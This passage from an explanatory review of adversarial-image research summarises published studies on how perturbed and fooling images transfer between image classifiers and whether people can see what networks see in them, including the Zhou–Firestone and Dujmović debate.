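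$$\max_{x'} \; \log \Big( \sum_{k=1}^{4} \alpha_k \, J_k(x') \Big)$$

where *J*ₖ is network *k*'s confidence in the target and the weights *α*ₖ are all one quarter. The researchers then tested the picture on the fifth network. A pattern that works on four networks is less likely to depend on the details of any one of them, and the target label now transferred in 11 to 46 per cent of cases. These pictures needed a larger typical change, about 30. For untargeted errors a change of about 17 was enough, and the fifth network mislabelled 94 to 100 per cent of the pictures. Goodfellow later summarised this as a certain success for pictures that had fooled five substitute networks, but the table he reprints has four substitutes in each test and some failures.

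Different networks also tended to make the same mistake, even when the images were not designed to produce a particular wrong label. When two networks both misclassified an untargeted image made against VGG-16, they gave the same wrong label in 13 to 40 per cent of cases, depending on the pair. That is far more than the one in 999 expected if wrong labels were random. This comparison slightly overstates the effect, though, because networks tend to confuse similar classes, so we would expect some agreement even without a shared weakness.

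Liu and colleagues submitted 400 altered pictures to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, without knowing its network, training data or list of labels. Most untargeted pictures fooled it. Of the targeted pictures, 57 per cent of those made with VGG-16 and 76 per cent of those made with four networks got labels unrelated to the original object. Only 2 and 18 per cent, respectively, got labels close to the target. One picture of rose hips, with the target "stupa" (a Buddhist monument), was labelled "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". The researchers had to judge by eye which labels counted as close because Clarifai used its own vocabulary.

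### Fitting the source too closely

How well a picture transfers also depends on the method used to make it. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) compared several methods on large ImageNet classifiers, using two copies of Inception v3 that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training pictures, and two related designs. It suggests that the methods that most reliably fool the network they were made for may transfer least well. Kurakin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they printed and photographed their pictures, since the crude one-step changes were the most likely to still fool the classifier.

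In both cases, a long search can produce details that only the source network responds to. Gu and colleagues describe many attempts to prevent this. One method randomly resizes and pads the picture at each step, so that the perturbation can't depend on the exact position of each pixel. The resulting images fool other networks more often, but the source network slightly less often. The logic is the same as in ordinary training, where varied examples make a network less likely to memorise details.

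### One pattern for many pictures

The perturbations so far were computed separately for each picture. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes the label of most pictures it is added to. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a pattern *v* that satisfies

$$P\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\big) \geq 1 - \delta$$

where *k̂* gives the network's label, *P* is the probability over natural pictures and *δ* is the share of failures they were willing to accept.

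The program starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of training pictures. If the pattern already changes a picture's label, the program moves on. Otherwise it computes the smallest addition to the pattern that would change the label, adds it, and trims the pattern back to the allowed size. It repeats the pass until the pattern changes the labels of enough pictures.

The researchers made the patterns from 10,000 training pictures and let them change each colour value by at most 10 out of 255. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, which the program had not used, each pattern changed between 78 and 94 per cent of the labels given by the network it was made for. A pattern made for GoogLeNet from only 500 pictures, fewer than one per class, still changed more than 30 per cent of the labels.

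Across six networks, a pattern made for one changed 39 to 74 per cent of the labels given by another. The highest rates were between closely related designs, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. But the VGG-19 pattern also changed at least 53 per cent of the labels on every other network, including GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. These rates include every changed label, even when the change corrected a network's mistake.

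On CaffeNet, a network similar to AlexNet, a universal pattern changed about 85 per cent of the labels, while random patterns of the same straight-line length changed 10 per cent, which suggests that the pattern's design matters a great deal. The network also assigned the altered pictures a small number of "dominant labels". Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, which would make them easy to reach from many different images.

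### Fooling images on a second network

The main evidence for fooling images comes from tests by Nguyen and colleagues on indirectly encoded images, the ones with regular shapes. They trained pairs of networks with the same design and data but different random starting weights, evolved images against each network, and ran each network's images through the other. They used 300 images per network for MNIST and 1,000 for ImageNet.

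| Result on the second network (per cent of images) | ImageNet | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Same first label as the source | 64.4 | 46.0 |
| Same first label, and both networks over 99 per cent confident | 6.1 | 27.3 |
| Same first label expected from even guessing | 0.1 | 10 |

The second network gave the same label far more often than chance would predict, and the gap was larger for ImageNet. High confidence on both networks was much rarer. On MNIST, this reflects confidence lost in transfer, because nearly every evolved image had close to 100 per cent confidence on the network it was evolved to fool. On ImageNet, the search often failed to reach 99 per cent confidence even on the original network, so the 6.1 per cent figure probably understates how much confidence carried over.

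When both networks gave an image the same label, the source network, which had guided the search, was more confident in 96.6 per cent of cases for ImageNet and 92.2 per cent for MNIST. The images therefore contain something both networks respond to, but are also partly tuned to the source. On MNIST, the images for 9, 6 and 2 transferred best. Separate runs of evolution produced similar patterns for each of these digits, as expected if the search was finding something the networks had in common.

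Transfer was weaker between networks with different designs. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7 per cent of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, and the figure in the other direction was 17.3 per cent. Both rates are still about 200 times what random guessing would produce.

Averaging the answers of several networks does not always stop fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues used the mean confidence of CaffeNet, AlexNet and GoogLeNet to guide their search for such images. After 4,000 generations, they had fooling images with a mean confidence of at least 90 per cent for 231 of the 1,000 classes. Each of these images fooled all three networks, because with a mean that high, no network could be less than 70 per cent confident, even if the other two were at 100 per cent.

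The median over all classes was 65.2 per cent, which is weaker evidence because two networks at 98 per cent and one near zero would give about the same mean, and CaffeNet and AlexNet are closely related. The test also differs from a transfer test because all three networks were used to make the images. It shows that images that fool all three exist and that a search can find them. Transfer tests measure how often a search that uses only one network finds such an image.

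### Why the two sets of figures don't compare

The 61 to 95 per cent that Liu and colleagues report for perturbed pictures counts any wrong label, while the 17 to 21 per cent that Nguyen and colleagues report for fooling images counts only labels that match the first network's, so the two ranges do not show that perturbed pictures transfer better. Fooling images have no correct label, so by the first measure every one of them would transfer to every network. The share of images to which the second network gives any label with high confidence would be more useful, but the published figures for fooling images cover only matching labels.

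The targeted results are a closer match, since they too require a network of a different design to give the same label. Fooling images succeeded in 17 to 21 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 4 per cent for perturbed pictures from one source. The comparison is still uneven, because a perturbed photograph shows its original object, and a network that barely responds to the perturbation will give the right answer. A fooling image contains no competing object, so a weak trace of a starfish may be enough to put "starfish" first. The maker of a fooling image can also change it without limit.

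### From convolutional networks to transformers

Better methods have since raised the rate of targeted transfer between CNNs. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) used ResNet-50 as the source network and altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs by up to 16 out of 255 per colour value. Their search took 300 steps, varied the picture's size and position at random, and smoothed the direction of movement from step to step. The most effective version raised the target class's score before softmax instead of its confidence.

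The images were tested on eight CNNs, the vision transformer ViT, and CLIP. The class name that CLIP rated as the best fit for an image counted as its answer. The table gives the percentage of images that received the target label.

| Source network and quantity raised | Eight CNNs | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50, confidence | 4.6–40.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Standard ResNet-50, score before softmax | 15.3–77.9 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
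| ResNet-50 trained to resist changes of length 0.1, score before softmax | 52.5–84.0 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| ResNet-50 trained to resist changes of length 1, score before softmax | 47.2–67.0 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

The second row shows that target labels can transfer from a single network, at least between CNNs, contrary to the earlier impression that they almost never do. Transfer to ViT and CLIP remained rare from an ordinary source network but rose sharply when the source had some training against small perturbations. Since ViT and CLIP had not changed, some of the apparent gap between CNNs and transformers came from the choice of source network. Springer and colleagues also found that too much of this training reduced transfer again.

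A shared name or design did not reliably predict whether images made for one network would fool another. Among the eight CNNs in the second row, a revised version of ResNet-50 itself had the lowest rate, 15.3 per cent, and DenseNet-121 had the highest. Liu and colleagues had also found that images made against one ResNet did not reliably fool another ResNet better than images made against VGG-16 did.

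These rates come from 2021 models and methods, so they don't establish how often pictures transfer to current multimodal systems. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) considers how a company could estimate the risk for its own classifier. It argues that testing every possible source network is infeasible and proposes choosing a few by how similarly they respond to the same pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most CNNs score between 0.32 and 0.57 against one another. To cover different weaknesses, the test would include at least one source that is very similar to the company's network (above about 0.55) and one that is very different (below about 0.35). The paper reports no new transfer rates. The results for the revised ResNet-50 are a reason to measure similarity instead of inferring it from a network's design.

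### Why the images transfer

Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer with their linear account. If every network behaves roughly like a weighted sum, and training gives them all similar weights, the same perturbation will raise the same scores. Liu and colleagues tested this by comparing the gradients of their five ImageNet networks for the same picture. The gradients were almost at right angles, so the networks do not share one obvious direction of weakness.

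A perturbation may still transfer between two networks whose gradients are almost at right angles. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.0026. Suppose the gradients of two networks have a cosine of 0.05, which would also look like zero in a table. A perturbation made for the first network would then shift the second network's score about 19 times as much as random noise of the same size. It would shift that score only a twentieth as much as a perturbation made for the second network, so it would have to be about 20 times larger to have the same effect. The cosine of 0.05 is invented, but the result resembles what Liu and colleagues observed, which was little transfer at a typical change of 1.2 and plenty at 23.

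The calculation assumes that the gradient is constant over the whole distance, but it changes. When Liu and colleagues moved one picture along VGG-16's gradient, ResNet-152's label switched between right and wrong several times.

The same researchers mapped the labels around a photograph of an anemone fish, moving it along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction. The region labeled "anemone fish" had a similar outline for all five networks. Along the gradient, all three ResNets first switched to "orange". Farther out, the labels differed even between the ResNets. This fits the transfer results well, since every network misclassifies an image that leaves the shared region, but the wrong label depends on the network. However, the map covers only one plane around one photograph.

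Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a single network and computed the direction of the smallest change that would alter its label for each of many photographs. These directions mostly lay within a small part of the space of possible changes. A random pattern built from 100 of the main directions changed the labels of 38 per cent of new pictures, compared with 10 per cent for a random pattern without that restriction. If different networks learn some of the same directions, that would explain why universal patterns made for one network often work on another, but the experiment did not compare the directions of different networks.

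Boundaries could line up because the networks rely on the same patterns in the data, including non-robust features that people can't see. Targeted transfer, where the second network gives the same wrong label, is the better test of this idea. A perturbation can cause some error just by damaging the evidence for the original label, but to make both networks answer "ship", it has to add something that the second network also uses as evidence for "ship". Clarifai's answers "Buddha" and "temple" are hard to explain without such shared features.

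Springer and colleagues looked directly for features that networks share. They altered pictures until the last hidden layer of ResNet-50 responded to each one almost as it did to a quite different picture, then checked whether other networks also represented the two pictures similarly. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source, the representations were most similar in DenseNet-121, with a cosine similarity of 0.67, and target labels also transferred most often to that network. In ViT the similarity was only 0.07.

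But the two measures did not always match. EfficientNet-B4 had a cosine of 0.09, barely higher than ViT's, yet it gave the target label to 39.6 per cent of the targeted pictures. Springer and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks may share few features, and that a small number of very fragile shared ones could be enough for a label to transfer. The resemblance increased in every network they tested when the source network was trained to resist small changes.

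**Similar data.** Nearly all these networks learned from the same dataset, which could explain why they picked up the same features. The split MNIST experiment shows that transfer doesn't require training on the same individual pictures. But both halves came from one collection, so they would share any regularities in how the digits were written or scanned. Clarifai is better evidence that transfer doesn't require a shared dataset, although nobody outside the company knew what its training data contained. CLIP learned from captioned images, and images made to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 very rarely fooled it. But CLIP also differs in design and in what it was trained to do, so the result can't be attributed to its data alone.

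Some images still fool networks that have different starting weights, designs or individual training pictures. Adversarial images therefore can't all exploit the accidents of one training run, which is the explanation Szegedy and colleagues set out to test. Much of the effect is still specific to the source network, since other networks classify transferred fooling images with less confidence and the smallest perturbations fail to transfer. The effect that does transfer must come from something the networks share, whether a regularity in the world, a peculiarity of the dataset or a consequence of training networks to sort pictures into fixed classes.

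## Can people tell what the network sees in these images?

Networks that weren't used to make a fooling image often give it the same label, so the image must contain something that several networks respond to. People might respond to it too. Nguyen and colleagues wrote that such images can be "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but they had not tested this on viewers. Zhou and Firestone tested it in eight experiments with 1,800 people recruited online.

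### Guessing the machine's answer

In all but one experiment, Zhou and Firestone told participants that a machine had named the objects in some pictures, sometimes with surprising answers, and asked them to guess what the machine had said. In the other experiment, the instructions didn't mention a machine. Each experiment had 200 participants, except the last, which had 400.

Four of the experiments used the same 48 indirectly encoded images, which Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet. In the first, people chose between AlexNet's label and a foil drawn at random from the labels of the other 47 images. They picked AlexNet's label 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For 45 of the 48 images, they picked it more often than the foil.

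A random foil can be easy to rule out. Someone looking at an orange-yellow blob may prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" just because bagels are that colour. The second experiment therefore used AlexNet's second-ranked label as the foil, which for the blob was "pretzel". For 71 per cent of the images, people still tended to prefer the first-ranked label. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can appreciate "deeper features" than colour. The second-ranked label was harder to reject than a random one, which they took as a sign that people and networks rank labels in a similar order.

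In the third experiment, people chose from all 48 labels at once. AlexNet's label was among the five most popular answers for 63 per cent of the images, compared with the 10.4 per cent expected from guessing. A fourth group chose from the same labels, but the question was simply "What is this?" Their answers matched AlexNet's about as often. Zhou and Firestone took this as evidence of a general agreement between people and machines that doesn't depend on trying to think like a machine. A blog post, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, points out that participants may just have been naming what they saw in both versions.

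The remaining experiments covered other kinds of image:

- **Static.** People saw eight directly encoded fooling images together. For each label, such as "robin", they also saw five photographs of the real thing and picked the static that matched best.
- **Digits.** People saw 100 handwritten digits in which a few altered pixels had changed the network's answer. They picked the digit they thought the machine had seen, which could not be the original one.
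- **Patches.** People saw 22 photographs with a square of noise in one corner, and chose between the network's label and a random foil.
- **Solid objects.** People saw three views of a computer-modelled object with a misleading surface texture, and made the same kind of choice. There were 106 such objects.

In all eight experiments, people matched the network more often than guessing would predict.

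### Looking like a bagel

Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can predict how a machine will label an image, whether the label is right or wrong, better than researchers usually assume. They inferred that people and networks use, or at least can use, some of the same features to connect a picture with a label. They did not think that participants had recognised most of the images spontaneously, and doubted that anyone could have named the target without some idea of the options. But a CNN also has to pick from a fixed list of labels.

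This led them to distinguish between looking *like* something and looking *to be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without looking to be one. People can report both judgements, but a standard CNN can give only one kind of answer. On this view, the orange-yellow blob does look like a bagel, at least more than it looks like a baseball. The person and the network may be responding to the same resemblance, but only the person can add that the blob is not a bagel.

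The distinction helps explain why a network picks "bagel", but not why it is so confident. If the blob merely resembles a bagel, it also resembles a pretzel, and a network could divide its confidence between the two labels. Zhou and Firestone suggest that people's answers might also look confident if someone treated them as votes and put them through softmax, but that depends on how the votes are scaled. If 60 people choose one label and 40 choose another, softmax gives the first label a share of almost 1 when applied to the raw counts, but 0.55 when applied to the proportions 0.6 and 0.4.

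They also proposed the "knowable noise" conjecture, that an attack will tend to produce images people judge to resemble the target class if three conditions hold. A physical sensor such as the eye must be able to detect the noise that the attack adds, the image must be robust and transfer to other systems, and the system under attack must recognise a wide range of images as accurately as people do.

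The conjecture allows exceptions, such as the three images in the first experiment for which people tended to choose a random label over the network's. It also doesn't cover the panda image that a network labels "gibbon". Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in that picture, partly because of the limits of human eyesight.

### How 88 per cent can mean five images out of 48

Apart from the 74 per cent in the first experiment, Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of people who did better than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used Zhou and Firestone's published data to calculate how often, on average, people agreed with the network. The table shows both measures in per cent.

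| Images and choices | People above chance | Mean agreement | Agreement from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirectly encoded, random foil | 98 | 74.2 | 50 |
| Indirectly encoded, second-ranked label as foil | 91 | 61.6 | 50 |
| Indirectly encoded, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| Indirectly encoded, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90 | 10.0 | 2.1 |
| Static, eight images | 81 | 29.0 | 12.5 |
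| Altered digits, nine options | 89 | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| Patches, random foil | 87 | 73.5 | 50 |
| Solid objects, random foil | 83 | 59.6 | 50 |

The two measures differ most in the third and fourth rows. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone who guesses will match the network on one image on average, so anyone who matched it on two or more counted as above chance. The average participant in the third row matched it on 4.9 images. Most people therefore counted as above chance, even though they typically disagreed with the network on 43 images. None of the 335 people in these two experiments matched it on half of the images.

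To show how low the bar was, Dujmović and colleagues calculated how blindfolded participants would do. The probability that such a person matches the network on exactly *k* of the 48 images is

$$P(k) = \binom{48}{k}\left(\frac{1}{48}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{47}{48}\right)^{48-k}$$

This gives 36.4 per cent for no matches, 37.2 per cent for exactly one, and 26.4 per cent for two or more. Someone with one match is exactly at chance, and Zhou and Firestone counted half of these people as above it. So 26.4 + 18.6 = 45 per cent of the blindfolded group would count as above chance.

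Participants varied a great deal. If everyone had matched the network with a probability of 10.1 per cent on every image, then by the same formula about 98 per cent of them would have counted as above chance. Only 88 per cent did, so some must have done much worse than average and others better.

The measure for images also had a low threshold. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) estimated in an earlier and shorter critique, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, that an image counted as above chance once about five people out of 200 chose the network's label. Zhou and Firestone reported that 79 per cent of the images met the threshold in the third experiment.

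Firestone was one of the reviewers of the 2020 paper, and the journal *eLife* published the reviewers' exchange with Dujmović and colleagues. He compared the dispute to testing a claim that a diet is "totally" ineffective. Researchers could measure the average weight loss or count how many people lose any weight. If 95 per cent of dieters lose weight, the diet can't be totally ineffective, even if most lose very little. In the same way, he argued, his results refuted the claim that fooling images are totally unrecognisable, which was all they were meant to do. He added that readers would probably assume a baseline of 50 per cent, so learning that it was 45 should make the 88 per cent more impressive.

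Dujmović and colleagues accepted that the two measures answer different questions and removed the phrase "statistically unsound" from their paper, but they did not accept that Zhou and Firestone had made only a modest claim. Zhou and Firestone's paper also described "surprisingly universal agreement", which a reader could take to mean that 98 people out of 100 would give an image the network's label. Dujmović and colleagues also pointed out that Nguyen and colleagues had only said it was *possible* to make totally unrecognisable images, not that every fooling image was unrecognisable.

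Firestone also objected to how much attention Dujmović and colleagues gave the 48-label experiments. He and Zhou had designed these to be taxing, and people often answered within a few seconds, too quickly to have read every label. Dujmović and colleagues replied that choosing among many labels is closest to the network's own task. They had also found the result striking, because agreement was almost five times the rate expected from guessing.

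The blog post uses a stricter measure, counting only people whose own score was significantly above chance. By that measure, 81.2 per cent passed in the first experiment, 31.3 per cent with the second-ranked label as the foil, 47.4 per cent with 48 labels and 8.4 per cent with the static. The last figure is only weak evidence that people cannot match the static to its label, because each person made just eight such choices and needed at least five matches to pass under the 99 per cent confidence interval used there. A test with so few choices would miss most people with a modest ability.

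The post raises a more serious problem with the digits, where people answered "8" for a large share of the images, whatever label the network had given. Always answering "8" would match the network only when its label was also "8", so this habit doesn't easily explain the average agreement of 16 per cent. But it means that many answers had little to do with the altered pixels, and 16 per cent is close to the 11.1 per cent expected from guessing.

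### Harder foils

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses, using features such as colour to rule out unsuitable labels. If so, their agreement with the network should fall when all the labels suit the picture. In the first of five experiments, the researchers showed 200 people ten of the 48 images, with four labels to choose from for each. One image contains a fluorescent orange curve, and AlexNet labels it "volcano". Half of the participants chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all objects that could plausibly appear with such a curve. The other half chose between "volcano" and three random alternatives.

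People chose the network's label 49.8 per cent of the time when the foils were random. They chose it 28.5 per cent of the time when the foils were similar-looking, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The network had chosen from all thousand ImageNet labels, including the foils, with over 99 per cent confidence for each image.

A simple model shows how far elimination can explain such results. Suppose people never rule out the network's label, fail to rule out each random foil with probability *q*, and guess among the labels that remain. With *n* foils, their expected agreement is

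$$\frac{1-(1-q)^{\,n+1}}{(n+1)\,q}$$

Suppose people guess among the labels they can't rule out, which always include the network's label and include each random foil with probability *q*. With one foil, they agree with the network with probability 1 − *q*/2, so the 74.2 per cent agreement in Zhou and Firestone's first experiment gives *q* = 0.52, meaning that people could rule out about half of the random labels. The model then predicts 46 per cent agreement with three random foils, close to the 49.8 per cent that Dujmović and colleagues found. With 47 foils it predicts only 4 per cent, but the actual figure was 10 per cent.

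A few images that people simply recognise could account for part of this gap. But Dujmović and colleagues had checked their ten images to exclude obvious cases such as the chain-link fence, and agreement still averaged 7.9 per cent with 48 labels. Elimination therefore seems to explain much of the agreement when there are few labels, but people also preferred the network's label to some labels they couldn't rule out.

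Firestone called the experiment almost a form of "double-dipping", because the researchers had picked foils by eye that fitted the images well and then found that other people also thought they fitted. He had never claimed that people would rank the network's label first out of a thousand, and people still agreed with the network slightly more often than chance. He also thought his own second experiment had already shown that harder foils reduce agreement.

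Dujmović and colleagues agreed that double-dipping was a danger. To limit it, they had excluded foils close in meaning to the network's label, such as "acoustic guitar" for an image labelled "electric guitar". They argued that people could not single out one label from features that let the network do so with 99 per cent confidence. They did not claim that people would fall to chance if given all thousand labels.

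They also rejected the comparison with Zhou and Firestone's second experiment. When a network puts more than 99 per cent of its confidence in one label, the second-ranked label has less than 1 per cent and need not be the one a person would find most tempting. The evidence for "deeper features" depends heavily on using that second label as the foil, and the results with similar-looking foils weaken that evidence considerably.

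### Good and bad images of the same class

Agreement also varied greatly between images. In the 48-label "What is this?" experiment, people agreed strongly with the network on a few images, including the chain-link fence, which Dujmović and colleagues say nobody would call uninterpretable. Others had a feature that fits several classes, such as the repeated rectangles of the "computer keyboard". For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance. AlexNet's label was the most popular answer for only about a fifth of the images, and on average it ranked tenth.

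Firestone objected that this description made the agreement sound rarer than it was. If 21 of the 48 images were at or below chance, the other 27, a majority, were above it. In his first experiment, with one random foil, 41 were above chance.

The differences between images might mean that a network learns some classes, such as chain-link fences, in a human-like way and others differently. If so, people should agree with the network about any fooling image it assigns to one of the human-like classes. To test this, Dujmović and colleagues used the five images that Nguyen and colleagues had made for each class. They first asked 100 people which of the five looked most like the class and which looked least like it. They then showed the "best" images for ten classes to one new group of 100 and the "worst" to another, with three random foils for each image.

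People who saw the best images agreed with the network well above chance, and those who saw the worst agreed significantly below chance, though the network was equally confident about both sets. For example, people chose the network's label "tile roof" 75 per cent of the time for the image in the foil experiment, but only about 17 per cent for another image of the same class.

This is strong evidence against the idea that people and networks share a concept of some classes but not others. However, it doesn't show how often people fail to see the resemblance, because the researchers deliberately used extreme images. Firestone made this objection to an earlier version, for which the researchers had chosen the images themselves. He and Zhou had used the images that Nguyen and colleagues displayed in their paper, and they predicted that the method would produce a mixture. The researchers added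 the preliminary vote at the reviewers' request, but the groups still saw only the highest- and lowest-ranked images from each set of five.

### Digits and fresh static

The 48 images in the dispute are all indirectly encoded and were made to fool a network trained on ImageNet. To find out whether people could decipher other fooling images, Dujmović and colleagues tested ten images for each combination of the two encodings and two datasets, making four sets. Each of the 198 participants labelled all four sets, choosing from the same ten labels for every image in a set.

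People's agreement with the network was 26 per cent for the ImageNet images, where guessing would give 10 per cent. It was 13.5 per cent for the indirectly encoded MNIST images and 10.4 per cent for the directly encoded ones, which is no better than guessing. Even the 13.5 per cent may overstate what people saw, because they tended to answer 0 or 1. After the researchers allowed for this, agreement was 10.2 per cent on 16 of the 20 MNIST images.

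Agreement varied widely around the ImageNet average. In the 2019 version of the work, Dujmović and colleagues reported agreement of between 5 and 59 per cent for individual indirectly encoded images, and between 3 and 53 per cent for static. People also reported far less confidence in their answers than the network's 99.6 per cent, and they were least confident about the MNIST images.

Firestone suspected that an unfamiliar label had lowered agreement on one image. The image has a red patch in the middle, and the researchers had offered the label "lesser panda", although ImageNet also allows "red panda". They replied that people did no better than chance on some images with familiar labels, such as "cheetah" and "soccer ball". If the word "red" did help because of the red patch, people would be guessing from colour, as the researchers had argued.

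People failed most clearly on images of static that Dujmović and colleagues made. They started with random pixels and followed the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18 gave the target label over 99 per cent confidence. In each trial, each of the 200 participants saw three of these images alongside five photographs of the target class, and picked the image they thought contained the object. Their choices matched the networks' labels at the chance level of one in three for both networks, and they did not do significantly better than chance on any single image.

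This differs sharply from Zhou and Firestone's result for evolved static, where agreement was 29 per cent against a chance level of 12.5. One reason may be that their eight images are not quite featureless. Zhou and Firestone note that each contains a small, often central "object" visible on close inspection, and the blog post calls these objects quite pronounced. People also saw the same eight images on every trial, so they could remember which ones they had already used and rule them out.

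The trend line in the post shows agreement rising from about 23 per cent on the first trial to 35 per cent on the last. Zhou and Firestone attribute this to practice, but a process of elimination would have the same effect. Neither can explain why people did almost twice as well as chance on the first trial, when they had no earlier answers to learn from. So people do seem to have found something in the evolved static that was missing from the static made by following the gradient.

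Firestone accepted that this experiment "really does show chance-level classification" and called it the most interesting contribution of the paper. He thought the limits of human eyesight might explain the result, but Dujmović and colleagues reject that explanation. The knowable-noise conjecture applies only to images that are robust and transfer between systems. The researchers made each image against a single network and did not report whether it fooled any other, so the experiment doesn't refute the conjecture.

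### Images that fool ten networks

The reviewers asked whether people's disagreement with networks about fooling images shows that the two work differently. Two networks can also disagree about these images, and nobody infers that those networks work in fundamentally different ways. In response, Dujmović and colleagues added an experiment with images that transfer between networks. From 10,000 images that Nguyen had evolved, they selected 20 that at least nine of ten CNNs labelled the same way, with a median confidence of 92.6 per cent.

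The researchers again offered people four labels per image. To choose similar-looking foils, they first asked 20 other people to suggest labels for each image and used the suggestions as a guide, so the choice depended less on the researchers' own impressions. People chose the networks' label much more often than chance when the foils were random, but slightly but significantly less often than chance when the foils were similar-looking.

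The researchers also calculated that two randomly chosen networks gave an image the same label over 90 per cent of the time, while a randomly chosen person and network did so about 10 per cent of the time when the foils were similar-looking. The 10 per cent is hard to reconcile with the rest of the experiment. Guessing would give 25 per cent, and people's average agreement with the networks, as reported in the paper, was only 0.31 standard deviations below that, or roughly 22 per cent with 20 images per person. Even 22 per cent is far below the agreement between networks. People also agreed with one another more than they agreed with the networks, so they were not answering at random.

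This is the closest test so far of the knowable-noise conjecture, since the images are visible and fool many networks. People saw some resemblance to the target class when the foils were random, which fits the conjecture, but with similar-looking foils they saw at least as much resemblance to other classes. The test was harder to pass, though, because the first author chose the 20 images after removing any that simply looked like members of their class, which are the cases where the conjecture is most obviously right.

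### What both sets of data support

Zhou and Firestone's results rule out the strongest reading of "totally unrecognizable". People connected many of the evolved images with the network's label more often than chance, and the reanalysis confirmed this for all eight experiments. Firestone told the editors that Nguyen had since agreed that the phrase might have been an overstatement. But the data do not show that people can usually predict the network's label. They did so for one image in ten when choosing from 48 labels, did hardly better than chance when the foils resembled the picture, and could not do it at all for static made by following the gradient.

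The two sides still disagree about what the agreement means. Firestone wrote in his review that he, too, had always thought people were making educated guesses. Dujmović and colleagues replied that the original paper had concluded the opposite when it credited people with noticing "deeper features". The paper supports them, although elsewhere it describes both people and CNNs as just picking the most suitable label on offer.

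If AlexNet labels an image "volcano" partly because of an orange curve, and a person guesses "volcano" for the same reason, both have used the same feature, which is a form of overlap even if the feature is superficial. But the person thinks the curve fits a volcano, a lighter or a table lamp about equally well, while the network assigns 99 per cent confidence to one of them. None of these experiments establishes that the network used the feature people noticed, because nobody removed the orange curve to see whether the label changed.

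A more recent test, in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, uses 1,008 images that target four classifiers and for which models make opposing predictions, rather than relying on researchers to choose foils by eye. Sixty people each judged 168 of the images. They agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time, and 17 other models agreed with them 67.3 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. On the images that targeted them, the four classifiers agreed with people at close to the chance rate.

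A simulation shows that the test could have detected agreement. When one of the four classifiers answered in place of people, its agreement on the images targeted at it was between 85 and 88 per cent. The high agreement between people means that they saw similar things in the images, but what they saw did not indicate which of the opposing labels a targeted classifier would give.

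## Do small perturbations affect human vision?

Most of the images in the label-guessing experiments contained patterns or noise that people could plainly see. The perturbation in the panda picture is far fainter, and people still name a panda. It may still bias them slightly towards another label, but the panda is so obvious that a slight bias would not change anyone's answer. Researchers at Google therefore designed experiments that could detect even a slight bias.

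### Pictures flashed for 63 milliseconds

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed pictures so briefly that people made mistakes even with unaltered ones. A small drop in accuracy is easier to measure when accuracy starts below 100 per cent. A brief flash also gives the brain less time to use its feedback connections, which the CNNs in the study lacked.

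Nobody can compute a gradient for a human brain, so the perturbations had to transfer from networks to people. To make transfer more likely, the researchers attacked ten CNNs at once. They placed a "retinal layer" in front of each, which blurs a picture increasingly towards its edges, as the eye does. They based the amount of blur on measurements of macaque vision and on the distance between the viewer and the screen. The search therefore could not rely on details too fine for a person to resolve.

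The pictures came from three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. For a picture of a cat, the search sought a perturbation that made the networks classify it as a dog, changing pixel values by at most 32 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. People can see a change of that size on a screen, but they generally still name the original object when they have unlimited time. The 38 participants classified one picture per trial by pressing one of two buttons. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of high-contrast noise.

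Any noise might make a flashed picture harder to recognise, so the experiment had two controls. In one, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it. This kept the amount and texture of the noise the same, but the noise no longer lined up with the object. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks for fewer than 1.5 per cent of pictures, whereas the aligned ones succeeded 57 to 89 per cent of the time.

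The other control used pictures for which both answers were wrong. Participants might see an airplane, perturbed by up to 40 levels towards "dog" or "cat", and have to choose between those two labels. If the perturbation only made the picture worse, they would choose the target class half the time. They chose it significantly more often for all three pairs of classes, and the effect was strongest for spiders and snakes. They also responded faster for pairs with a stronger effect, which suggests that they were more confident.

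When the right answer was available, people made more mistakes with aligned perturbations than with flipped ones, although for spiders and snakes the difference was only borderline significant (*p* = 0.05). Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report the same experiment again in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, and give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the average increase in errors.

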